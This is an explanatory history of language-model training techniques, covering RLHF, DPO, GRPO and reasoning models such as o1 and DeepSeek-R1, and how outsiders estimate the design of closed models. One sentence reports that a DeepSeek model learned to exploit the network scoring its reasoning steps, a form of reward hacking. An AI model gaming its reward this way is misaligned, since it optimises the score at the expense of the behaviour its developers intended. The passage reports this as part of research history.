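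The first OpenAI product known to have used the full method was text-davinci-003. OpenAI released it on 28 November 2022, according to *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* by Scale, which supplied the human feedback. ChatGPT followed two days later. OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT with the InstructGPT method and also used conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant.

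| Step | Date | Months after the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, GPT-2 | September 2019 | 27 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | September 2020 | 39 |
| First InstructGPT on sale, trained on demonstrations only | January 2021 | 43 |
| InstructGPT becomes the default, without reinforcement learning | January 2022 | 55 |
| text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT | November 2022 | 65 |

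Rival labs had also trained assistants with RLHF. Anthropic described one in April 2022, and DeepMind described another, called Sparrow, that September, but neither lab released its assistant as a product that year. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and Meta released the chat version of Llama 2, also trained with RLHF, in July. By then RLHF was probably standard practice for leading chatbots, about six years after the first paper.

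### What filled the five years

The mathematics changed little between 2017 and 2022. The reward loss stayed essentially the same, and the penalty was in place by 2019. The idea also didn't have to spread to new researchers, because several people worked on it at more than one stage. Paul Christiano co-wrote all four papers, and Jan Leike co-wrote the first and last. Long Ouyang worked on the summaries, InstructGPT and ChatGPT. John Schulman co-invented PPO and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel credits him with leading the creation of ChatGPT. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's 2023 retrospective, argued that Schulman's team would have built RLHF or something equally good without the earlier work.

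For the first two years, no language model was good enough to make RLHF worthwhile. RLHF mostly makes a model more likely to give good answers that it could already produce. OpenAI described it as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 had acquired in pretraining, and training the largest InstructGPT model took only 1.6% as much computation as training GPT-3. GPT-2 had far fewer such abilities. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts that it had written without fine-tuning, only six were accurate.

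The copying problem of 2019 arose because labellers rewarded copying. Fixing it took another year, with instructions and training for labellers and thousands of hours of paid work. Judging responses then became harder when requests were open-ended, and even the screened InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning also took a lot of compute and was easily destabilized. Training Stiennon's 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer took about 320 GPU-days. PPO needs an additional network that estimates future reward, and Stiennon's team kept it separate from the language model because its early updates could damage that model. Ouyang and colleagues found that training 175-billion-parameter reward models could be unstable, so they used one with 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning also made InstructGPT worse at translation and reading tests, and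 they had to mix ordinary pretraining text into the training to recover most of the loss.

OpenAI's customers provided not only demand but also data on what to train for. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and most of InstructGPT's training prompts came from them. About 57% of these prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while about 18% were classification or question answering, the main tasks in public datasets. When Ouyang's team instead fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public datasets, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly four times out of five.

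Scientific problems in RLHF itself therefore caused only a small part of the delay, perhaps the year between the copying model and the good summaries. The two years before that were spent waiting for scientific progress in pretraining. Most of the 26 months after the summaries paper went into scaling, collecting data and deciding what to sell.

It is less clear how much reinforcement learning contributed to ChatGPT's success. ChatGPT also had a newer base model, dialogue data and a free chat window, so one side in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was wrong to claim that RLHF was about the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The other side's claim, that imitation works nearly as well, has some support, because OpenAI's customers used imitation-trained models for most of 2022. But 73% of the time, labellers preferred the RLHF version of InstructGPT to one trained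 only to imitate demonstrations.

In Scale's comparison, text-davinci-003 classified restaurant and shop reviews far more accurately than its imitation-trained predecessor when the prompt contained no examples. With four examples, it was slightly less accurate, at 87.2% against 91.6%. This suggests that the gain was in following instructions without examples, which suited chatbot users especially well because they rarely supply any.

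### Direct preference optimization

In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution to the penalized objective. For any reward r, the best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, with rewards of 1 and 0. The best model gives the first answer 88% of the time if β is 0.5, and almost always if β is 0.1.

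The formula is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward loss depends only on the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Replacing π* with the model in training, π, gives the DPO loss:

Loss = −log σ(β log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)))

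In the example with β at 0.5, the first answer's probability rose from 50% to 88% and the second's fell from 50% to 12%. The two terms are about 0.28 and −0.72, and their difference is 1, the original gap in reward. The language model thus contains its own reward model, and training it resembles ordinary fine-tuning. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

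The formula for the best model also predates DPO. Ziegler and colleagues used it in 2019 to estimate the maximum reward their method could reach, and the DPO paper cites still earlier work. Deriving DPO from the formula takes a few lines of algebra, but DPO was not published until 44 months after the 2019 paper. Few groups trained on human comparisons before ChatGPT, so few had a reason to look for a less demanding method.

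DPO spread quickly after its publication in May 2023. Rafailov and colleagues had tested it on models with at most 6 billion parameters, where it matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Hugging Face used it for the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr five months later, in October, and Mistral used it for the instruction-following version of Mixtral in December. Meta listed both PPO and DPO in the training of Llama 3 in April 2024, 11 months after the paper. In its July report, which covered the 405-billion-parameter version, Meta said it had used DPO instead of PPO because DPO needed less computation and produced models that followed instructions better. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simplicity and stability as DPO's advantages over RLHF.

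The main weakness of direct preference optimization is that it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which represent the model's answers less well as the model changes. Ziegler's team had found the same problem in 2019, when a reward model trained only on the original model's summaries led to worse results than one that kept receiving new comparisons. Meta addressed it by training in several rounds, each with new comparisons from the latest models. Meta also still trained a reward model to pick the best of several sampled answers as examples for fine-tuning.

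### What later recipes kept

Developers have since combined reinforcement learning and DPO more often than they have used only one. Meta described training Llama 4, released in April 2025, with light fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then light DPO. The Allen Institute for AI put DPO before reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 that November. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Z.ai's GLM-5 (February 2026) were trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then in a general stage that used reward models.

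People now make fewer of the comparisons between answers that models are trained on. Zephyr was trained on GPT-4's ratings, and Olmo 3's preference pairs mostly combine an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a very small Qwen model, on the assumption that the large model's answer is better. The KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point during reinforcement learning, has also become optional. Olmo 3 omits it, which is less risky when a program can check the answer than when a learned reward model has to predict what people would like.

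## How quickly rivals reproduced reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Developers train them with rewards from programs that check answers, which makes human judges unnecessary for problems with a definite solution. OpenAI announced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. Within six months, six rivals had released their own.

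### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. With one attempt per problem, the older GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the 2024 problems, o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full o1, then unreleased, solved 74.4%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83.3%. Accuracy improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. Human testers strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

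OpenAI said in the announcement that the model used reinforcement learning and chains of thought, but it did not describe the rewards, the training problems or the amount of computation. Apart from a few published examples, it also hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary, listing "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

### Previews and models that matched o1

The table gives scores for one attempt per problem. OpenAI released the full o1 in December, and its score is for a version from later that month. Google's score is for a January update.

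| Model | Developer | Release | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 | 52.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 27 November 2024 | 76 | 50.0 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | 84 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 79.8 |
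| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 77.5 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 158 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 61.3 |

The two November models matched o1-preview, but not the full o1, on contest mathematics. DeepSeek (2024) announced "o1-preview-level performance" on AIME and another mathematics test, and promised to release open models later. Dataconomy (2024) noted that DeepSeek's model had no model card yet and that users could send only 50 messages a day. The Decoder reported that anyone could download Alibaba's QwQ, but that it sometimes switched languages or got stuck repeating its reasoning.

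DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 were the first to match or come close to the full o1 on this test. R1's lead of 0.6 points is less than one of the contest's 30 problems. On the 2025 contest, held after R1's training, R1 solved 75% and o1 80%. R1 also trailed on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%), and by much more on a test of factual knowledge (30.1% against 47.0%). It led on 5 of 11 measures, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests but was somewhat weaker elsewhere.

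R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI announced o1 and 46 days after it released the full o1. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also reports a 130-day lag using a broader index, which means o1-preview already scored at least as high as R1 on that index. The 46-day lag therefore applies only to R1's strongest subjects.

The February models are harder to rank. xAI advertised a score of 93.3% for Grok 3 on AIME 2025, but this counted the most common of 64 answers to each problem. Anthropic said it had focused less on contest problems when training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a lower AIME score doesn't necessarily mean the model was further behind.

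### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek published R1's weights together with a detailed account of its training, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The reinforcement learning algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simpler version of PPO. PPO's extra network for estimating future reward is usually about as large as the language model. GRPO does without it. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and software compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

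Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A is called the advantage. DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so rare successes count for more. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the comparison provides no training signal.

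Training then raises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Clipping keeps one batch of answers from changing the model too much. With ε at 0.2, making a good answer more than 1.2 times as likely as before doesn't increase the objective further. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, because a tight limit discarded the training signal from many tokens. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference model. DeepSeek set D's weight, β, to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point.

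Dropping the extra network saves memory and avoids having to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer, which is difficult because the model may later correct a mistake in its reasoning. In DeepSeek's test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO with a common default setting did much worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage was therefore mainly that it needed fewer computing resources and was easier to use.

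DeepSeek published the GRPO algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1, and used it in a large model, DeepSeek-V2, that May, three months later.

### What R1-Zero learned without examples

R1-Zero was an experiment on the way to R1. DeepSeek started from the pretrained base of DeepSeek V3 and went straight to reinforcement learning, with no example answers. One reward was for correctness, which a program checked by comparing the model's mathematics answers with known results and running its code on test cases. A second reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

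Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when its most common answer out of 16 attempts was scored. Its answers also grew much longer. It began to recheck its work and try other approaches, and words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent.

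DeepSeek describes a sudden rise in its model's use of the word "wait" as an "aha moment". The word was rare early in training and spiked after step 8,000. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and the model's score and answer length both jumped then. Some of the late change may therefore come from the higher limit rather than a new strategy.

R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed Chinese and English and often failed to follow instructions. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of readable examples of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples and a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored far higher than R1-Zero on a test of following instructions (83.3% against 46.6%), but only slightly higher on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest and lower on GPQA.

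The final training runs, on 512 NVIDIA H800 chips, took 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 hours for R1, or less than 12 days in total. At $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $294,000, including the creation of the fine-tuning data but not the earlier experiments. The base model had cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A company that already had a strong base model could therefore try the method several times within the 130 days.

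### Cheap follow-ups

On 31 January 2025, a group led from Stanford University published s1, a reasoning model that took 26 minutes to train on 16 H100 chips. They collected 1,000 difficult questions, had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out the reasoning for each, and fine-tuned Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on these examples. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50%. When the model tried to stop early, their software could add the word "Wait" to make it continue, which raised the score to 56.7%, or 17 of the 30 problems.

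s1 beat o1-preview on this contest and showed how few examples can bring out long reasoning in a good model. But it did not use reinforcement learning, and it needed a finished reasoning model to write the examples. It reproduced the behaviour of a reasoning model, not the way to make the first one. It was also well below R1 and the full o1.

In a more direct comparison, DeepSeek trained one copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on R1's 800,000 examples.

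| Model with 32 billion parameters | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5 distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 |

Distillation took less compute than reinforcement learning and worked much better for a 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning alone only brought the model level with Alibaba's November 2024 preview. But in March 2025, six weeks after R1, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that it said was comparable to R1. The company credited reinforcement learning on a strong base model (quoted in Willison, 2025, *QwQ-32B*).

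### Ideas that everyone already had

The idea of having a model write out its reasoning was public long before o1. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solved more problems when the prompt contained worked examples with intermediate steps, a technique they called chain-of-thought prompting. It required no further training, so anyone with access to a large model could use it immediately.

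Researchers soon used chain-of-thought reasoning in training as well as prompting. In March 2022, a method called STaR had a model attempt problems and then fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. That October, nine months after chain-of-thought prompting was published, Google included chain-of-thought examples in the fine-tuning of Flan-PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. The first prominent model to use large-scale reinforcement learning on its own chains of thought, o1, came 32 months after the prompting technique was published.

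On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Jason Rute wrote in a discussion among Lean proof assistant users that OpenAI's approach was "very reminiscent" of methods for proving theorems by computer (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*). Those methods also combined search with reinforcement learning.

Rivals that knew the general idea still had many options. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps of the reasoning, which OpenAI had promoted in a 2023 paper. But DeepSeek found that steps were hard to define and check, and that the model learned to exploit the network that scored them. DeepSeek also tried the kind of tree search that had worked for the board game Go, but there are far more ways to continue a text than moves in Go. Rewarding only the final result was simpler and worked better.

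### Base models and earlier work

A strong base model seems to have been essential. When DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, their answers got longer and more repetitive, but their AIME scores didn't improve. Only models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters clearly improved. In the peer-reviewed version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek concludes that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning. Few developers had base models this strong in 2022, which may explain much of the delay between STaR and o1.

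The type of text used in pretraining evidently matters as well as model size. DeepSeek also applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-following version.

Several companies were probably working on reasoning before September 2024. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on using more computation at inference. DeepSeek already had GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Anthropic was hiding some of Claude's "thinking" text from users, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, but this doesn't show that it was training Claude with reinforcement learning on long reasoning.

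Still, o1 probably affected what rivals did next. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, described Alibaba's preview as "clearly inspired by" o1. OpenAI had shown that more reinforcement learning and longer answers kept improving the results, which made it much less risky to use scarce chips on the same approach. DeepSeek's preview came 69 days after o1, long enough for a team that already had the algorithm and a base model to do several training runs, so the timing doesn't show how much DeepSeek owed to o1 and how much to earlier work.

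### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

In January 2025, the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek later told the referees of its paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had been trained on AI-generated text from the web. *DeepSeek-R1* says that some of the web pages contained "a significant number" of answers from OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek had not intentionally added such data in the last phase of pretraining.

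Some details support DeepSeek's account. The base model's training data ends in July 2024, two months before o1 came out, so its web text should contain few or no answers from o1. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning, which would have been the most useful material to copy. Reinforcement learning also improved Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1.

DeepSeek has not published its training data, so none of this proves that it used no OpenAI outputs. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure it hadn't, but that other labs' replications suggested the recipe was good enough without them. The evidence best fits a limited role for OpenAI's outputs. Ordinary answers from OpenAI's earlier models may have improved R1's base model, but R1 probably didn't need to copy o1's reasoning. s1, by contrast, relied mainly on reasoning from another company's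 model.

### GPT-3 took much longer to reproduce

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's study of nine models for Rethink Priorities, traced how other groups caught up. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, was the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 and share the result, though researchers had to apply for access to the largest version. Those 23 months were more than five times as long as the 130 days from o1-preview to R1.

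Cottier found that the main obstacle to reproducing GPT-3 was access to computation, followed by expertise. He estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT, and attributes most of the difference to better chips and public knowledge about training. Including trial runs, the totals were about $49 million and $6 million. A team reproducing GPT-3 had to pretrain a very large model from scratch, which few people had done at the time. By late 2024, several companies already had suitable base models, and most of the new work in building a reasoning model was in post-training.

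In both cases, learning that something worked may have helped companies that already had the resources more than learning exactly how it worked. Of the factors Cottier identified, publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped rivals up the most. DeepMind and Google already had the necessary staff, data and chips, and seemed to be held back mainly by not realizing how useful such a model would be. He estimates that if OpenAI had kept its results private, another group would have made a comparable discovery about six months later, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months.

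### Later advances

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs. The companies announced their results two days apart, too little time for one to copy the other, so they must have been working in parallel. DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November, according to the United Nations University, and reported a gold-level score on the same problems. That was 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, almost exactly the lag between o1-preview and R1. However, DeepSeek tested its model months after the solutions had become public, while the OpenAI and Google DeepMind models had faced new problems.

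Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed models on sets of benchmarks. In reasoning, R1 was still 12.1 points behind, and its May 2025 update closed the gap after 8.5 months. The next big change was the rise of agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks. On the agent benchmarks, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

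Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each generation. The latest drop was less than half, at 44% for one pair of models and 29% for the other. Developers can also train on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks, so models with equal scores may still differ in everyday use. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

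## Dating techniques inside closed models

OpenAI published o1's results but not its training method, much as with GPT-4 eighteen months earlier. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 is a transformer fine-tuned with RLHF, but gives no further details of its architecture, size, hardware, training computation or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had given the number of layers, the width and the batch size. Most developers of closed models now disclose about as little as OpenAI did in 2023, so outsiders have to date techniques from other public information.

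### Official statements

A developer's public statements are the best evidence of which techniques its closed model uses, because the developer knows how the model was built. In February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 and said it was a mixture-of-experts model. A leading closed model therefore used mixture-of-experts no later than 85 months after the January 2017 paper "Outrageously Large Neural Networks".

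The Gemini 1.5 announcement doesn't show when Google began using mixture-of-experts in its closed models. Google had trained research models with experts since at least January 2017. Its Gemini 1.0 report, published two months earlier than the announcement, did not mention experts, but Google may have used them without saying so. Google also did not say how many experts or parameters Gemini 1.5 had.

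Some official statements are too vague to apply to a particular model. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made such a statement on 4 December 2026. He said that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure. Vladimir Nesov, replying under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the largest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

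### Open weights from a closed developer

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone can inspect their design, so the evidence about them is as good as for DeepSeek V3.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists RMSNorm in the pre-norm position, RoPE, SwiGLU and grouped-query attention. The larger model has 128 experts per layer and uses four for each token. Every second attention layer covers only the latest 128 tokens, a pattern OpenAI traces to GPT-3. The card also reports the use of FlashAttention, which nobody could have detected from the weights.

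OpenAI stored the expert weights in 4.25 bits each, which is 4 bits per weight plus an 8-bit scale factor shared by 32 weights. This lets the 117-billion-parameter model fit on one 80 GB GPU. OpenAI documented 4-bit expert weights several months before DeepSeek documented them for DeepSeek-V4.

According to the card, OpenAI also post-trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those for o3, extended the tokenizer from GPT-4o, and reused a GPT-4o filter for dangerous training text. The card does not state that any closed model shares the architecture. Nearly every part of the design has a published source, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep its unpublished ideas out of a model that rivals could inspect. The release therefore gives only a lower bound on what OpenAI knew by August 2025, and the company may have known much more.

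### Turning gpt-oss into an interval

The training data for gpt-oss runs to June 2024 and the models were released on 5 August 2025, so pretraining must have finished between those dates. Grouped-query attention was published in May 2023, which puts the lag from publication to the end of pretraining at 13 to 27 months. The length of the training run does little to narrow this range, since the larger model's 2.1 million H100-hours would take about nine days on 10,000 chips or three months on 1,000.

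The same two dates give an interval for each of the other techniques. The last column shows the lag to the first well-documented large model from any developer.

| Technique | First public description | Months to gpt-oss | Months to first documented large use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | January 2017 | 89–103 | 59 (GLaM) |
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | 56–70 | 26 (Gopher) |
| SwiGLU | February 2020 | 52–66 | 26 (PaLM) |
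| RoPE | April 2021 | 38–52 | 12 (PaLM) |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | 25–39 | 9 (LLaMA) |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | 13–27 | 2 (Llama 2) |

Even the shortest possible lag to gpt-oss is 11 to 30 months longer than the lag in the last column. The lags are probably this long because gpt-oss was the first language model since GPT-3 whose design OpenAI described in detail. OpenAI is unlikely to have been that far behind Google and Meta on every technique.

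OpenAI's own first use of grouped-query attention has a wider interval, though the latest possible date is still August 2025. If OpenAI learned of the technique from the paper, the earliest is May 2023, for a lag of 0 to 27 months. But multi-query attention had been public since 2019, so OpenAI may have developed the grouped version independently before the paper appeared, which would make the lag negative. There is no latest date for OpenAI's first use in a closed model, because gpt-oss is not closed.

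### Documentation, prices and staff talks

Product documentation is a reliable source on features that customers have to know about. Anthropic offered a discount for cached prompts in August 2024, so it had prefix caching by then, though it could have used the method earlier without passing on the savings. Documentation rarely covers choices that customers never see, such as the optimizer or the type of normalization.

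Ordinary token prices are much weaker evidence. In November 2023 OpenAI priced GPT-4 Turbo input at a third of the GPT-4 price. Fewer active parameters, a smaller KV cache, larger batches, newer chips or a lower profit margin could each explain the cut. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, says that estimates of model size based on inference cost are uncertain by a factor of two or more, because outsiders have to guess the hardware, batching and software.

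Employees have direct knowledge, so their papers can be nearly as reliable as official statements. Google researchers, for example, disclosed that their company used speculative decoding. Talks are less precise. In a recorded conversation about GPT-4.5 from April 2025, OpenAI staff said they "kind of used the convention" that each whole GPT number is a 100-fold step, according to the notes in *GPT 4.5*. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so this suggests about 3 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. But it is unclear whether the 100-fold step counts only extra computation or also gains from better methods, a distinction that a history of techniques needs. The next comment in the notes also gives the step incorrectly as "10x".

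In the same conversation, the staff also said they test models on OpenAI's internal code because no model has seen it in training. The GPT-4 report describes the same test. OpenAI used it to check a forecast of GPT-4's loss, which was based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

### Press reports about GPT-4

In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. A month later the newsletter SemiAnalysis reported 16 experts of about 111 billion each, two of them active per token. The two accounts differ on the number of experts but give the same total of about 1.8 trillion parameters, and both may come from the same few people. NVIDIA later used a model called "GPT-MoE-1.8T" in its chip comparisons, which many people took as confirmation, but OpenAI has never confirmed the design.

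The date OpenAI began using mixture-of-experts depends on whether press reports about GPT-4 are right. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. If it used mixture-of-experts, OpenAI adopted the technique within 67 months of the 2017 paper. OpenAI's first confirmed use is in gpt-oss, up to 103 months after the paper, or three years later. The reports about GPT-4 are probably true, since two accounts and NVIDIA's label support them, but a history should list the earlier date as reported rather than confirmed.

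### Estimates from the outside

Outsiders can also study a closed model through its answers. The most precise result is for the model's width, the number of entries in each token's vector. The last layer turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but all are combinations of the few thousand numbers in the vector. With enough sets of scores, outsiders can use linear algebra to find how many independent numbers the scores depend on.

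In March 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the widths of several OpenAI models through the company's public interface, and OpenAI confirmed the results. The method gives a model's exact width at the time of the test, but no information about its attention, normalization or experts. OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces after learning of the method.

Other methods estimate size from what a model has memorized. Storing more facts takes more parameters, so a model that can answer questions about many obscure facts must be large. Li tests models with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The 90% range extends about threefold in either direction, so for an estimate of one trillion parameters it runs from roughly 330 billion to 3 trillion. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) instead tests how well models continue famous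 texts and reports only a lower limit on size.

Part of the error comes from differences between developers. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that factual recall rose steadily with the logarithm of size across 16 dense open-weight models, but Llama models did better than the overall trend and Gemma and Qwen models did worse. An outsider can't know which of these a closed model resembles.

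These estimates could still provide indirect evidence of a mixture-of-experts design. Recall depends mainly on total parameters, while the cost of running a model depends more on active ones, so a large gap between the two estimates would suggest that the model uses experts. If one estimate is off by a factor of three and the other by a factor of two, the errors can combine to a factor of six, so a fivefold gap would mean little. DeepSeek V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, a gap too large for errors of that size to explain.

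Estimates based on scaling laws leave even more room for error. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used GPT-4's published loss curve to estimate the model's size soon after its release. Ordinary scaling implied about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion tokens of training text, around 60 times what had been available for GPT-3. Since that much text seemed implausible, the paper instead proposed a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.1 trillion parameters. This lower figure is fairly close to later press reports, but the estimate changed fifteenfold depending on whether GPT-4 was assumed to use mixture-of-experts, the technique a historian would want to date.

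### Errors in both directions

When a lab secretly uses a technique before disclosing it, the true lag is shorter than the documented one. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that a loss chart Anthropic published in December 2026 includes three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. Suppose the August model used a new technique, a university group independently published the same idea in October, and Anthropic disclosed its use of the technique a year after the paper. The documented lag would be 12 months, but the true lag would be minus two months.

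Closed developers appear to have made large improvements that they haven't explained. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Better data, more computation and new techniques could all have contributed, and the curve doesn't show how much each did. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also relays concerns about a change of tokenizer and the small amount of test data, though he doubts that the acceleration is an artifact. McCandlish's statement suggests that, at Anthropic at least, better algorithms account for much of the recent progress. Adoption lag is counted from publication, so it is undefined for unpublished techniques.

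Closed models don't necessarily use the same techniques as the best open ones. DeepSeek introduced latent attention in May 2024, and it worked well in a leading open-weight model that December. But OpenAI's gpt-oss, released 15 months after latent attention was introduced, used grouped-query attention. OpenAI may have used latent attention in other models, or something better, or neither. Guessing an adoption date from open models would make adoption look faster than the evidence allows. A guessed date for Muon would have the same problem, because its documented large uses are all in open-weight models.

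The lag from a technique's publication to its use in a documented model, such as RoPE's 12 months to PaLM, is an upper limit on the time to its first use in any large model, because an undocumented model may have used it earlier. It doesn't show how long a typical closed developer took. Estimates of the time to standard practice can be too short or too long, because closed models may have adopted a technique before open ones, after them or never.

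### What transparency scores measure

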